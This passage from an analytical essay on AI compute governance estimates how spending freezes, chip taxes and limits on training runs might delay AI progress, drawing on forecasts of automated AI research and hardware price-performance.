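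These opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data are also weak, because the estimates assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. If the ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong. The second result would also matter less if researchers learned to predict large-scale results from small experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists this as one of several ways around a compute shortage.

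AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which could make research labour much more plentiful. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues rules out AI researchers accelerating progress without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such acceleration would happen only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Self-reports from Anthropic's engineers imply about 9% per point since early 2025. That is probably too high, but the true figure seems to be rising. If it passed 15%, algorithms could improve faster and faster even under a compute freeze, and all the longer delays calculated here would be too long.

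AI systems that do research also run on chips, however. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip tax would therefore reduce the supply of both AI labour and experiments, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would not directly affect either.

### From chip sales to cheaper chips

Cotra's formula also treats spending and hardware as separate, although chip research may slow if spending on chips stops growing.

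In the forum discussion where one participant raised this link, another estimated that computing power per unit of chip area was growing 1.35-fold a year, with smaller transistors contributing a factor of about 1.25 and better chip design about 1.1. This participant expected FLOP per dollar to grow about 1.4-fold a year until 2045 if nobody had built artificial general intelligence by then, slightly faster than in Cotra's forecast. Part of that growth would come from a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margins shrank. A third participant replied that the margin makes up only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so eliminating it would give buyers a third more compute per dollar.

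The participant who had raised the link was more worried about the factor of 1.25, because sales of AI chips will have to fund most of the future growth in semiconductor research. Sales of mobile phones and other devices might fund some of that research. New chip technology also takes many years to reach the market, so the investment boom of the 2020s could keep prices falling well into the 2030s even if sales then levelled off.

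Nobody in the discussion had measured how strong the link is, but the delays given earlier for 2030 provide a range. At the measured rates, a spending freeze in 2027 causes a delay of 2.2 years if hardware keeps improving and 3.5 years if it stops improving at once. Because chip development is slow, the true delay for such an early date is probably near the lower end. The link matters more over decades and could double the delay from a spending freeze.

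If a spending freeze stopped hardware progress and, as a result, halved the speed of algorithmic research, the 2.2-year delay would become 10 years. That is an upper estimate for 2030, but it shows how much the 2.2-year figure depends on lowering one input while leaving the others unchanged.

Which inputs should change depends on the policy. Final training runs account for only a small part of chip sales, so a limit on the cost of a single run would have little effect on chip research. One can reasonably represent such a limit by lowering the spending ceiling alone. A lasting limit on data centres would reduce chip sales directly, so one should represent it by lowering the growth of spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency together.

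The restriction itself may also reduce spending. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and more compute produces better AI. A policy that slows AI progress would weaken this loop and leave developers less to spend in later years. Because developers depend on outside investors, their budgets could shrink even before a strict limit took effect, as soon as investors expected one.
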